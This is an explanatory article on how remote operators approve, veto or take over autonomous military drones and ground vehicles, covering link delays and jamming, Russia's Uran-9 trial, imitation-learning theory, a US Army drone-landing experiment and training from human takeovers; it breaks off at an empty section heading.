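# Remote human intervention in training and early deployment of autonomous military systems

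## What remote human intervention is and what it is for

Remote human intervention means keeping a person, usually some distance away, ready to correct or stop a military machine that otherwise runs itself, such as a drone, boat, aircraft or ground vehicle. The remote operator watches the machine over a data link, a radio or satellite connection that carries pictures to the operator and commands to the machine. Armed forces rely on remote operators most while a system is in training and when units first use it, because its software still makes errors that nobody has found.

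In a demonstration at Fort Knox, Kentucky, on 15 October 2026, one operator supervised four self-driving off-road vehicles developed under a programme of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Campbell and Slayton (2026), in *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets*, describe one vehicle driving itself up a hill and stopping abruptly halfway when its sensors picked out a possible target. Two others moved up in support. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權* (2026), the lead vehicle then waited for orders while the operator decided how to respond, and a human-controlled launch of a simulated rocket hit a target about 300 yards away. The pause would also have let the operator reject the target if it had been harmless.

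### Forms of intervention

An intervention is any human act that changes or stops what an autonomous system is doing. Interventions range from approving the system's plan to ending its mission.

| Form | What the operator does | What follows if the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Permits an action that the machine has proposed | The action does not happen |
| Veto | Cancels an action that the machine is about to take | The action goes ahead |
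| Redirect | Sets a new route, area or task while the machine keeps steering itself | The machine continues its present task |
| Take over | Assumes direct control of the machine | The software stays in control |
| Abort | Ends the mission | The mission runs on, unless an onboard rule ends it |

Approval and veto look alike on an operator's screen, but they have opposite effects when the operator doesn't respond. If the link fails, a weapon that needs approval holds its fire, while a weapon subject only to a veto shoots. The tests at Fort Knox used approval. The operator "has to approve any type of engagement", according to a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*.

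*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Red Cross, describes two forms of human control in existing weapons. Robotic sentry guns detect and track a target, then pass control to a command centre for the decision to fire. Systems that protect a vehicle by shooting down incoming missiles work too fast for the crew to approve each shot, so the crew can only switch them off. Some weapons also carry a fail-safe, an onboard rule that works without an operator or a communications link. It deactivates the weapon, cancels its mission or destroys it if the weapon strays outside its programmed limits.

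### Three jobs that conflict

The most obvious purpose of an intervention is to prevent immediate harm. For example, an operator might stop a vehicle before it drives into a ditch, or refuse a strike on the wrong target.

An intervention also produces training data. Each correction is an example of what the machine should have done, which engineers can use to improve its policy, the learned rule that turns what it senses into what it does. In *MILE* (2025), a method for training robots from interventions, a human oversees the robot and may take control at any moment. The method trains the policy on a record of the whole process, including the stretches when the human left the robot alone.

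Interventions also measure reliability. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines an intervention rate, which in simplified notation is

$$r = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{k_1}{T} + \frac{k_2}{T} + \dots + \frac{k_N}{T}\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of runs, *T* is the length of a run in time steps, and each *k* is the number of steps in one run with an active intervention. The result is the average share of time spent under intervention. If a robot makes ten runs of 100 steps and needs help for five steps in each, the rate is 5 percent. One long intervention and many short ones can give the same figure, so a takeover rate (takeovers per kilometre, hour or mission) adds information about how often interventions occur.

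The rate of human intervention should fall as training works. In *ARMADA* (2025), a system in which people share control of several robots, it dropped by 23.3 percentage points after two rounds of retraining, compared with 8.8 points for an earlier method. But *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that fewer interventions do not necessarily indicate improvement if failures increase. The rate also falls when an operator stops paying attention.

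The jobs conflict because an operator who steps in early to prevent damage also hides what the machine would have done next. In *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study of robots doing high-precision manual tasks, the human and robot together completed 98 percent of the supervised runs. To measure how the robot performed alone, the researchers had to run a separate block of trials in every round, typically 50, in which nobody intervened. They also froze the policy within each round, so that all the results from that round came from the same software. If a programme continually retrains its machine, part of its takeover record will come from versions no longer in use.

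Early rescue also affects the training data. A correction starts from wherever the mistake has led, so it teaches recovery. If the robot drops an object, the correction shows how to pick it up again, but the more useful lesson is how to carry it without dropping it. Ankile and colleagues therefore had the operator finish the rescue, put the object back at its starting point and perform the whole task properly (a demonstration). They also trained part of their system on outright failures, which a cautious operator keeps out of the data by stepping in early. Failures can be allowed on a laboratory bench, where a dropped part does little harm, but nobody will let an armed vehicle drive into a crowd to see whether it would have braked.

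Operators' interventions are also imperfect. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot through three tasks. They tended to step in after progress had stalled for a while rather than at a single bad move, and their corrections were often worse than the actions of a well-trained policy. A simulation with eight participants is thin evidence about soldiers. But if the pattern holds for them, a takeover log records when operators lost patience as well as where the machine went wrong, and a policy that copies every correction will copy some poor ones.

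Good records preserve some of the evidence of how the machine would have performed without an early intervention. *Physical AI* recommends storing the motion the policy proposed separately from the motion the machine executed. It also counts any run with a takeover as assisted, even if the machine finished the task by itself afterwards.

### Stages of release

Letting a machine fail is the most direct way to see what it would do unaided, so developers try to let it fail first where failure does little damage. They usually begin with simulation. The U.S. Army's *Unmanned, unmatched* describes an Army test centre that uses virtual environments and hardware-in-the-loop testing, which connects real components to simulated surroundings. Developers then move to a test range, where the real machine drives or flies with a safety operator ready to take control and few bystanders nearby.

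Military units then try the system themselves. *2CR Tests Cutting Edge Robotic Tech During xTech|Edge* (Saldivar, 2026) describes one such trial, in which soldiers of the US 2nd Cavalry Regiment put suppliers' ground robots through infantry tasks at a training area in Germany in March 2026. Supervised combat use follows, and then unsupervised use. Unsupervised use is not new. Boulanin and colleagues describe landmines, which nobody can supervise, as arguably among the oldest and crudest autonomous weapons. Fences and warning signs failed to protect civilians from them, and a 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines.

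Each step makes the conditions more realistic and an unassisted failure more serious. In practice the order is less strict, because a machine that has passed a stage for one task may return to it for a new one. DARPA's off-road driving software went through a demonstration with Army units in October 2025, according to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing*. A year later, with target-finding and strikes added, vehicles from the same programme were at Fort Knox for what the agency treated as an experiment, and it planned to gather soldiers' feedback that December. Boulanin and colleagues caution against relying on the early stages, because careful design and testing cannot replace the judgement of the people who carry out a particular attack.

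### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military autonomy usually sort systems by the human's place in "the loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the machine needs a person's approval for each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the machine acts without anyone taking part.

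The labels are less exact than they look, because they depend on which part of a task is being described. *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, a training card made in collaboration with Britain's defence science laboratory, uses the AMRAAM air-to-air missile as its example. A pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and launches the missile, which flies to a set volume of sky, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft and works out how to hit it. The pilot is in the loop for the launch decision but out of it for the missile's final approach. The operator at Fort Knox also had two roles, on the loop for driving and in the loop for firing.

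"Semi-autonomous" is similarly ambiguous. In weapons policy, including the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, it means a system that engages only targets a human has selected. The AMRAAM qualifies because a pilot chooses its target, although no one steers it. Among engineers who test vehicles and aircraft, the word means a machine that drives or flies itself under human supervision, whether or not it is armed. An unarmed truck that follows a track under supervision is semi-autonomous only in this engineering sense. The U.S. Army's *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today’s Battlefield* uses the word in the same sense for vehicles at an August 2026 exercise.

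### What distance does to control

All of these forms assume that the operator can see what is happening and act in time. Distance undermines both.

Delay harms direct control the most. In 2016 US Army engineers in Michigan supervised and drove a modified Jeep on a test range in South Australia. *Using long-distance control, Army tests robotic vehicle along challenging Australian terrain* (Aliotta, 2016) quotes the programme's leader, David Conger, as saying that a lag of only 100 to 300 milliseconds makes an operator who works the throttle and steering significantly less effective. The lag from Australia was about one second, in which a vehicle travelling at 36 kilometres an hour covers ten metres. Conger concluded that remote operation needed "at least some level of autonomy", so that the vehicle could handle the moment-to-moment driving.

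A one-second lag matters little when an operator is approving a strike or setting a new destination. It matters much more when the operator has to take direct control, which is the form of intervention that deals with sudden errors. The Jeep's sensors detected rocks and trees well but had trouble detecting potholes and ditches far enough ahead to stop, and a remote driver would be too late to correct that kind of mistake.

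Remote operators also perceive less than a driver on the spot would. Puscas (2022) points out in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* that everything a remote operator senses of the machine comes through the interface. The operator cannot hear the engine, feel the vehicle tilt, or see beyond the camera frame. A supervisor who has not been driving must first work out what is happening, and Boulanin and colleagues describe operators in emergencies who cannot do so in time. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, slows their reaction further.

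More people can help with remote intervention. Boulanin and colleagues cite a staffing formula from the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke that calls for one human per vehicle, one per payload (a weapon or sensor package) and one safety officer. Under this formula, four vehicles with one payload each would need nine people. The Fort Knox concept assigns one operator to four vehicles, which assumes that software can now do most of the work of those nine people.

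The link can also fail without enemy action. During a US Navy test in August 2025, a global outage of the Starlink satellite network left two dozen uncrewed boats drifting off California and halted operations for almost an hour, according to a Reuters report carried by Marine Link (2026).

### The Uran-9 in Syria

Russia's trial of the Uran-9 in Syria shows these limits under combat conditions. The Uran-9 is a tracked robot the size of a small tank, armed with a 30 mm cannon. It had little autonomy, so the trial tested the link to its operators far more than its software. A. P. Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian Defence Ministry institute, presented the results at a conference in St Petersburg in April 2018.

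The designers intended operators to control the robot from up to three kilometres away. Among low-rise buildings, the range was 300 to 500 metres, according to Bendett (2018) in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots*. Operators lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. The short losses total at most 17 minutes and the two long ones at most three hours, so the rare long failures probably mattered most. Neither Bendett nor Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* gives the hours of operation, so the rate of loss cannot be calculated.

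The meaning of "loss of control" is also uncertain, as Task & Purpose noted at the time. A frozen picture, a command that never arrives and a vehicle that moves without orders are very different failures. The National Interest's *This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria* attributes the problem to hills and buildings that blocked the signal, and says such a short range is likely to expose the control vehicle to enemy fire. According to btvtinfo's blog translation of the findings (2019), the weapons operators watched a monochrome, low-resolution screen. Anisimov warned that an operator at a safe distance may have trouble understanding events around the robot and responding in real time.

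An unnamed industry source contradicts him in MilitaryLeak's *Russian Armed Forces to Receive 20 Uran-9 Unmanned Combat Ground Vehicle* (2021), saying that the vehicle had shown high performance in Syria. But the ministry's own researcher had less reason to flatter the product, and the industry source also said that work was under way on the robot's range, response time and bandwidth, which amounts to admitting the link problem. The military still accepted the Uran-9 into service in 2019, though Kohanets reports in *From Hype to Humiliation* that Russia has not deployed it in Ukraine.

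### Why jamming favours autonomy

None of these accounts attributes the Uran-9's losses to jamming, which is deliberately blocking a radio signal with noise. But an opponent can use jamming to cause the same losses at a moment of their choosing. They can also spoof satellite navigation to give the machine false positions.

The designer of a remotely supervised machine has to decide in advance whether it will stop, turn back or carry on when the link drops. Stopping is safest for bystanders, but an enemy who knows the machine will stop can defeat it with only a jammer. Turning back saves the machine but abandons the mission. Armies therefore have a strong reason to choose carrying on and to buy software good enough to do it, and Ukraine's remote pilots work under the same pressure. Anisimov's proposed remedies for the Uran-9 included secure communications and highly autonomous navigation that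 would keep working without satellites. Paul Rogers, who directed the US Army laboratory behind the Australian trial, likewise expected the answer to lie partly in anti-jamming antennas and partly in robots that sense a problem and adjust their mission.

But when a machine keeps operating through jamming, nobody can veto its actions, redirect it or take over, and these are the conditions its developers have had the least chance to observe. Any record of its errors has to be stored on board and recovered with the machine. The jammed part of the mission also adds no takeovers to the count, so unless the testers mark those minutes separately, the log will show them as flawless autonomous driving.

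## The US Army experiment that trained a drone through interventions

In *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018), Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory and Texas A&M University taught a simulated drone to land on a ground vehicle. A person first flew the drone, then let it fly itself and took the controls whenever it went wrong. The researchers compared this mixture with demonstrations alone and with interventions alone. The experiment was small and took place entirely in a simulator, but it directly tested whether a machine learns something from takeovers that it can't learn from demonstrations, as theory gives reason to expect.

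### Why imitation alone fails

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy a teacher. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, a person performs the task many times while a computer records each situation and the person's action. A learning algorithm then fits a policy that predicts the action from the situation.

A good pilot flies good approaches, so the recordings contain almost nothing about how to recover from a bad one. When the copy makes a small error, it drifts slightly off the pilot's path. It has fewer examples to go on there, so it errs more often and drifts further.

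Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. Suppose a task lasts *T* steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1 (for example, 1 if the drone is off course and 0 if it isn't). Suppose also that the policy disagrees with the teacher in a share ε of the situations that the teacher meets. Then

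$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where *J* is the expected total cost, π is the learned policy and π* is the teacher. With *T* = 50 and ε = 0.01, the policy can cost up to 25 more than the teacher, which is half of all the steps in the task.

A 1 percent error rate can do this much harm because ε is an average over the whole task. A policy with a 50 percent chance of error at the first step and no chance afterwards also averages 1 percent over 50 steps. If nothing can undo that first error, half of the flights lose all 50 steps, so the expected loss is 25 steps. If the policy instead has a 1 percent chance of a first error at every step, and also never recovers, the expected loss is about 11 steps. So 25 is an upper bound and the actual loss may be lower, although Ross and colleagues point to tasks in which the loss does grow with the square of *T*.

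Their remedy is an algorithm named DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner flies, and the teacher labels every situation it reaches with the correct action. The labels join the earlier data, the algorithm retrains the policy on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. The data now cover the places where the learner actually goes. If the policy disagrees with the teacher in a share ε of those places, the bound becomes

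$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

Here *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. With *u* = 1 and the same values of *T* and ε, the extra cost is at most 0.5.

The contrast between 25 and 0.5 depends on several assumptions. The two bounds measure ε in different situations, and an ε of 1 percent is probably harder to achieve in the untidy situations a learner gets into. Setting *u* to 1 assumes that the teacher can recover from any single mistake almost at once, which is reasonable for a drone that has drifted a little to the left but not for one that has hit the ground. If a single mistake can ruin the whole task, *u* may be as large as 50, which brings the bound back to 25. DAgger's guarantee also requires many rounds of training, and *Physical AI* cautions that such bounds do not guarantee performance with a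 finite amount of data. Both bounds measure only the extra cost relative to the teacher, so a policy that perfectly copies a clumsy pilot has no extra cost but still lands badly.

### Later results on the bounds

Later theoretical work has both weakened and strengthened the case against plain imitation. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that the quadratic penalty comes from a particular way of training. They trained with the logarithmic loss, which is high when a policy assigns a low probability to what the teacher did. If the teacher always acts the same way in the same situation, and the policy applies one rule throughout the task, the penalty then grows only in proportion to *T*. Under those conditions, interactive teaching cannot do better without further assumptions. The proof assumes that the learner's policy can represent the teacher's exactly,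 and Foster and colleagues accept that interactive teaching probably helps in practice, for reasons the theory does not yet capture.

The bounds above are useless for machines with continuous controls if every mismatch with the pilot counts as an error. A joystick can rest in any of infinitely many positions, so a learner almost never matches the pilot exactly, and ε is close to 1. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that when a smooth, deterministic policy learns only from recordings, its error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a machine that naturally settles down after a disturbance.

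They also identified two ways to avoid this problem. One is to use a more complex policy, such as one that commits to short sequences of actions instead of choosing each action separately. The other is to train on demonstrations varied enough to cover situations near the ideal path. Of the two, only varied demonstrations help with machines that may be unstable.

This result applies more closely to the Army's drone than the older bounds do, because the drone had continuous controls and its policy was a plain neural network that minimised squared error. Simchowitz and colleagues found that errors grew quickly when they tested that kind of network on a system designed to be difficult. The Army drone's task was easier in one respect, because an autopilot turned the policy's commands into target speeds and kept the aircraft level. There are therefore good theoretical reasons to expect corrections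 to help a drone, but no formula predicts how much they will help.

### From labels to takeovers

DAgger is awkward to use on a real aircraft. *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (2012) applied it to a small drone that had to avoid trees. While the policy flew the drone, the pilot moved a joystick that had no effect on it, so the pilot could not tell whether a command was too strong or too weak. The team partly fixed this by adding a line to the video that slid left or right with the stick. The pilot's reaction time also caused errors. If the drone suddenly turned towards a tree, the pilot corrected late, and the late command was recorded in the data as the correct one.

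DAgger also requires labels for every situation the policy reaches, including those just before a crash. The forest team trained on a subset of these situations instead, and argued that the guarantee still holds if a policy can learn to stay inside the safe region. According to Goecks and colleagues, the pilot in that project labeled each run afterward while watching slowed-down video. They objected that nobody was in direct control during the flight, so nobody could prevent a crash.

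A takeover solves part of the problem, because the human's command moves the machine and the human can see what it does. But it produces fewer labels, because the teacher provides none while the machine flies alone, even for errors that nobody noticed. The bound for DAgger therefore does not strictly apply to takeovers, though it explains why they should help. *Physical AI* places takeovers in a separate family of methods, whose best-known member is HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger, because the human decides when to step in).

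### The Cycle-of-Learning, step by step

The Army team's method belongs to the same family. It forms part of a larger scheme that Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern (2018), in *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction*, modelled on the way people teach each other. The landing experiment used the first two of its four stages, demonstration and intervention:

1. A person flies the whole task with a joystick, and the computer stores each observation together with the person's command.
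2. The computer trains a policy to give similar commands in similar situations.
3. The drone flies itself under that policy while the person watches.
4. When the drone starts to go wrong, the person holds down a trigger on the joystick, steers it back on course and releases the trigger.
5. The computer adds the observations and commands from the takeover to the original demonstrations.
6. The computer retrains the policy on the combined data, and the cycle returns to step 3.

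The network was retrained while the drone flew, so a correction could soon affect the drone's behaviour. Goecks and colleagues considered this important because a long delay forces the trainer to keep correcting the same fault without seeing any improvement. The network was small enough to retrain quickly, with three hidden layers of 130, 72 and 40 units.

Only the human's commands went into the training data. The computer did not treat a lack of intervention as approval, although *MILE* and some other methods do. Excluding the drone's own actions keeps its mistakes out of the training data, but it also discards everything the drone did well.

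In Warrior Maven's *Army Research Lab Uses AI to Land Drones on Tanks*, Waytowich shows the same routine with a drone landing on a tank. He can fly the drone himself to give demonstrations, let the software fly, and step in to correct its course.

### The landing experiment

The experiment used AirSim, a Microsoft simulator with realistic flight dynamics. A four-rotor drone started each attempt at a fixed height and a random horizontal position above a small pad on a ground vehicle. A landing was successful if the drone came down within half a metre of the pad's centre. An attempt ended when the drone reached the ground or after 500 time steps, about 48 seconds at 10.5 actions a second.

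The trainer saw only the picture from a camera pointing straight down. The policy received 15 numbers, including the drone's position, its speed and the location of the pad in the image. A separate, hand-written vision program found the pad, so the drone only had to learn to fly to it. The policy controlled roll, pitch, yaw and throttle.

Four people each trained drones under three conditions: demonstrations only, interventions only, and demonstrations for the first half of the episodes followed by interventions for the second half. They trained for 4, 8, 12 and 20 episodes, starting each time with an untrained policy. The team then tested each trained policy over 100 landings. The policy flew these landings without human help, so early rescues could not inflate the scores.

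| Measure | Demonstrations only | Demonstrations, then interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Successful landings after 8 episodes | 54.00% (standard error 8.95) | 74.75% (standard error 9.38) |
| Successful landings after 20 episodes | 76.25% (standard error 2.72) | 90.25% (standard error 5.63) |
| Human commands recorded over 20 episodes | about 2,530 | about 1,575 |

The mixture also did better after 12 episodes. Goecks (2020) notes in *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* that all three methods performed about equally after four episodes. Interventions alone did worst at every higher number of episodes. When a drone starts with random behaviour, its trainer has to correct many unrelated emergencies, and the drone learns slowly from these corrections. Demonstrations quickly teach it a roughly correct approach, and interventions then teach it what the demonstrations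 left out.

Averaged over all the amounts of training, the mixture used 32 percent fewer recorded commands than demonstrations alone and raised the landing rate by 12.8 percentage points. At 20 episodes it used 38 percent fewer, and the recorded commands for that condition add up to only about two and a half minutes of human flying. But the trainer had to watch the drone throughout the intervention episodes to know when to step in. The mixture therefore reduced the human attention required, which is scarcer than recorded commands for a military unit short of trained operators, by much less than 32 percent, if at all.

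With only four trainers, the size of the benefit is uncertain. If the two conditions are treated as independent, the 14-point gap after 20 episodes is about 2.2 times its standard error, and the larger gap after eight episodes is only 1.6 times. The same people trained under every condition, which makes the comparisons fairer, but practice in one condition may have helped in another. The mixture did better at 8, 12 and 20 episodes, which makes chance alone a less likely explanation.

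Goecks and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the drone learns by trial and error from a score. When the algorithm controlled only pitch and roll and the drone descended at a constant speed, it landed every time after about 500 episodes. When it also had to control the throttle, it succeeded less than 5 percent of the time after 1,000 episodes, and with all four controls it failed. The comparison somewhat favours the human-trained drone, because the reinforcement learner was told only whether each landing had succeeded. It still shows that a few minutes of human flying can help a lot when the only other signal is success or failure.

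The experiment provides less evidence about safety than its title suggests. Goecks and colleagues call training safe if a person can step in before a catastrophe. They did not report how many crashes the trainers prevented, and a simulated crash does no damage anyway. They also did not add the kind of communications delay that makes a remote takeover difficult. They expected a real drone to face gusts, poorer images and flight behaviour that the simulator had left out, and they noted that a small aircraft might have difficulty carrying the computer needed for retraining. Even in the simulator, the best method missed about one landing in ten.

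They also listed the need for constant supervision as a limitation, and proposed that a drone should estimate its confidence, then stop and ask for help when it was low. Two members of the team later worked on a similar approach in *Learning Flight Control Systems from Human Demonstrations and Real-Time Uncertainty-Informed Interventions* (Ganesh, Ramos and colleagues, 2023). Other methods request help when the situation looks unfamiliar or success looks unlikely. *Physical AI* describes one, ThriftyDAgger, that detects unfamiliar situations by training several policies and checking whether they disagree. These methods reduce the need for supervision, but a machine will not request help if it is confident in a wrong action.

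The same basic loop has also been used to train civilian drones. *Vision-based Navigation of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Orchards* (2025) follows almost the same steps. A pilot demonstrates, then the policy flies, and the pilot takes over when a failure seems likely. The algorithm adds only the pilot's actions to the data before retraining the policy.

### When to move to the next stage

The full Cycle-of-Learning continues after interventions. In the evaluation stage, the person stops controlling the machine and only scores what it does. In the last stage, the machine practises alone by reinforcement learning. Its scores come from a reward model, an estimate of what the person wants that is learned from their earlier demonstrations, interventions and evaluations. The cycle starts again when someone introduces a new task.

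Evaluating takes less skill than demonstrating, because the teacher needs to recognise a good landing but not perform one. But if the machine acts faster than a person can react, the algorithm cannot easily match a score to the action that earned it. People also change their standards as the machine improves, so they may later give a lower score to an action they praised early in training.

Waytowich and colleagues propose three criteria for deciding when to switch stages:

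- **Performance.** The machine moves on when it reaches a level set in advance, or when the trainer sees that it has stopped improving.
- **Available data.** The machine moves on when people can supply no more demonstrations, interventions or evaluations of the current kind.
- **Advantage.** The machine moves on when its own actions promise better results than the human's.

The advantage criterion uses a standard quantity from reinforcement learning:

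$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward expected after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and *V*(*s*) is the reward normally expected from that situation. A positive advantage means the action is better than usual. If the machine's chosen action has a higher advantage than the human's, the machine has little left to learn from human control, at least in that situation.

The performance criterion is the easiest to check, but it is only as good as the chosen measure and the test conditions. The data criterion depends on how much human input is available, so it can move a machine to the next stage when its teachers are no longer available, regardless of what it has learned. The advantage criterion compares the machine directly with its teacher, but it relies on a reward model learned from that same teacher. If the teacher never landed in a crosswind, the reward model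 has little basis for judging which of them would do it better.

All of these criteria concern which kind of teaching would be most useful next, but how much risk is acceptable when no human is supervising is a matter for the rules on fielding.

The landing experiment did not test the criteria. Its algorithm included a performance threshold, but the team set it at 100 percent and stopped training after a fixed number of episodes. The team also planned in advance to switch from demonstrations to interventions at the halfway point. Goecks and colleagues suspected that a better switching point exists and that it might differ between operators.

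*Integrating Behavior Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Improved Performance*, by Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues in the same group, then addressed the move from imitation to reinforcement learning. Imitation trains a policy to match a person, while reinforcement learning trains it to maximise a score, so a sudden switch can make a competent policy worse. The team first trained the reinforcement learner on human demonstrations and kept both goals active together. Goecks reports that the policy made the transition without losing performance. This solves the technical problem of switching, but a person still has to decide when the machine is ready for it.

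### How good corrections are as training data

The Cycle-of-Learning treats every human command as correct. Three later projects suggest that this assumption is often wrong. All three are civilian projects whose robots handle objects indoors, so their figures do not transfer directly to drones or armed vehicles. They found errors before a takeover begins, in its first moments and during the correction.

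People are slow to step in when a robot makes a mistake. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes Sirius, a system that learns from what a robot arm does on its own during deployment as well as from human takeovers. The operator took about two seconds on average to react to a mistake, and the robot performed about 15 actions in that time. If the algorithm treats everything before a takeover as acceptable behaviour, it teaches the robot to repeat those mistakes, so Sirius gives these 15 actions no weight in training.

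It also raises the weight of the takeovers themselves until they make up half of the training data. Each example receives the weight

$$w = \frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)}$$

where *P*(*c*) is the share of the data that belongs to a category such as takeovers, and *P**(*c*) is the share that the designers want. If takeovers make up 10 percent of the record, each one counts five times. Performance peaked at a share of one half in simulation. With a smaller share the rare corrections had too little influence, and with a larger one the data became less varied.

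Sirius outperformed the best earlier methods by 8 percent in simulation and 27 percent on real robots. But each task had only one operator, so the two-second window reflects that person's reactions and the tasks tested. A satellite link would delay interventions further, so the same window would leave some of the machine's errors in the data. This problem matters most for programmes that learn from complete driving or flight records, including takeover logs from military vehicles. The Army's landing method avoided it by discarding the drone's own actions.

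An operator's first actions after a takeover can be bad as well. *ROVE* (2026), a project at XPENG Robotics, trained a humanoid robot to erase a whiteboard and put bread in a toaster. To take over, an operator wearing motion-capture equipment and a virtual-reality headset had to match the robot's posture before moving it. Even skilled operators hesitated, pulled the hand back or spent time adjusting. *ROVE* therefore divides each assisted run into the robot's own attempt, the operator's adaptation and the recovery. It trains the robot to favour the human actions that a separate model predicts will advance the task.

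When the researchers instead trained the robot to copy all of the interventions, using HG-DAgger, it performed worse on both tasks than it had with demonstrations alone. It had learned the operators' hesitation. In the Army experiment, by contrast, interventions improved on demonstrations, probably because it is much easier to take over a drone with a joystick in the middle of a task than to take over the body of a humanoid robot. If so, whether interventions help or harm training depends partly on how good the takeover controls are.

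With its more selective method, *ROVE* raised the success rate over three rounds from 45 to 80 percent on the whiteboard and from 56.7 to 86.7 percent with the toaster. These percentages are rough because each policy had 20 trials on the whiteboard and 30 with the toaster. In a separate whiteboard test, the researchers moved the marked start of the recovery back to the moment of takeover, so that the adjustment period counted as good behaviour. With the other settings unchanged, success fell from 65 to 50 percent. The researchers concluded that marking the recovery slightly late and losing some useful corrections is safer than marking it early and including the fumbling.

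Corrections can still be poor after the operator has settled in, as they were for the eight participants in the *Q-OIL* study. Teegavarapu and colleagues checked about 40,000 moments of human control and found that the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections. In 30.1 percent of takeover segments, the robot ended further from its goal than it was when the human stepped in.

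The same people performed better when they demonstrated a task from the start than when they intervened. By the study's measure, their actions implied about 1.9 times as many steps to the goal as the best available action during demonstrations, and about 3.2 times as many during interventions. Taking over a task halfway through, from a position someone else created, is harder than doing the whole task oneself.

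To produce these figures, Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a strong policy for each task and used its estimates to score every action. An unusual but sensible human strategy could therefore score badly if the policy had learned to do the task differently. The participants also had simplified controls and could not rotate the robot's gripper. For these reasons, the study is better evidence that corrections are noisy than that humans are barely better than chance.

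Even good corrections can cause trouble when there is more than one way to do a task. In the *Q-OIL* study, a person might grasp an object from the left when the robot was learning to grasp it from the right. A drone pilot might similarly pass a tree on the left while the policy is learning to pass it on the right. A network that minimises squared error, like the Army's, tends to average conflicting examples, and the average of these two routes leads into the tree.

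*Q-OIL* therefore treats a correction as a hint. The algorithm adds a bonus to the actions the human took, which encourages the robot to explore near them, but task success ultimately determines what the robot learns. The bonus appears less often in the data as takeovers become rare. The method achieved success rates 10 to 50 percent higher than competing methods in simulation and on real robots. But the robot has to experiment and sometimes fail, so the method suits a laboratory better than an armed machine.

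Another response is to keep the main policy fixed and learn a small adjustment on top of it. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) distinguishes this approach from methods that retrain the whole policy. Its method updates the adjustment after each episode with a takeover, while the operator continues to make corrections. A fixed policy can limit the harm from a bad batch of corrections, but testers would still have to examine the policy and the adjustment together.

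Showing operators what the machine is about to do may also produce better corrections. Many recent policies plan several actions at once, so a bad movement may be partly complete before anyone can see where it leads. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) describes a system that displays the robot's proposed motion in the operator's view of the workspace, so the operator can take over before the error happens. The system then stores the rejected plan with the human's alternative, both starting from the same position, and trains the policy to prefer the alternative. An ordinary takeover does not provide this direct comparison. However, the rejected plan is still a prediction, and a preview helps remote operators only if it arrives over the link in time for them to act.

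## Off-road military vehicles trained on drivers' takeovers

Companies and military laboratories are training full-size off-road vehicles on human driving and human corrections. This is harder and riskier than training the Army's simulated drone, which had one task and could be restarted after every crash. A full-size vehicle driving across country can run into mud, brush and hidden ditches, and a bad mistake can wreck it.

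### Scout AI's training range

Scout AI, a California company founded in 2024, is developing Fury, a learned model meant to control military vehicles, aircraft and boats. In ASDNews' *Scout AI Awarded Army UxS Autonomy Contract* (2025), the company describes Fury as a fully learned system that drives using only cameras. Fury takes video and an instruction in ordinary language and produces driving commands.

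The company trains Fury at a centre called Forge near Paso Robles, California. Foxglove, which supplies the software Scout uses to monitor its robots, describes the routine. Former Army and special operations personnel run missions there five days a week, and the vehicles' onboard systems log every mission. Staff review the results in the afternoon and choose clips for training. Scout retrains the model overnight, and the vehicles run the new version the next morning.

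The feedback includes spoken remarks as well as a record of the controls. According to Nominal's *Mission Brief*, an account by the company that stores Scout's data, operators talk into a microphone during a drive and might note steep ground ahead or a "negative obstacle", meaning a hole or ditch. Software attaches each remark to the video and vehicle data from the same moment. Annotators later criticise the vehicle's behaviour, and operators add what they were thinking. A spoken note can explain why the operator disagreed with the vehicle, which a takeover alone does not show. Notes added afterwards are less reliable, because an operator who now knows about a ditch may wrongly remember having seen it.

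Both suppliers are using a satisfied customer to advertise their products, and neither publishes how often Scout's operators have to take over. Nightly retraining would make such a figure harder to interpret, since a week's takeovers would come from five versions of the model.

### Moving the supervisor out of the vehicle

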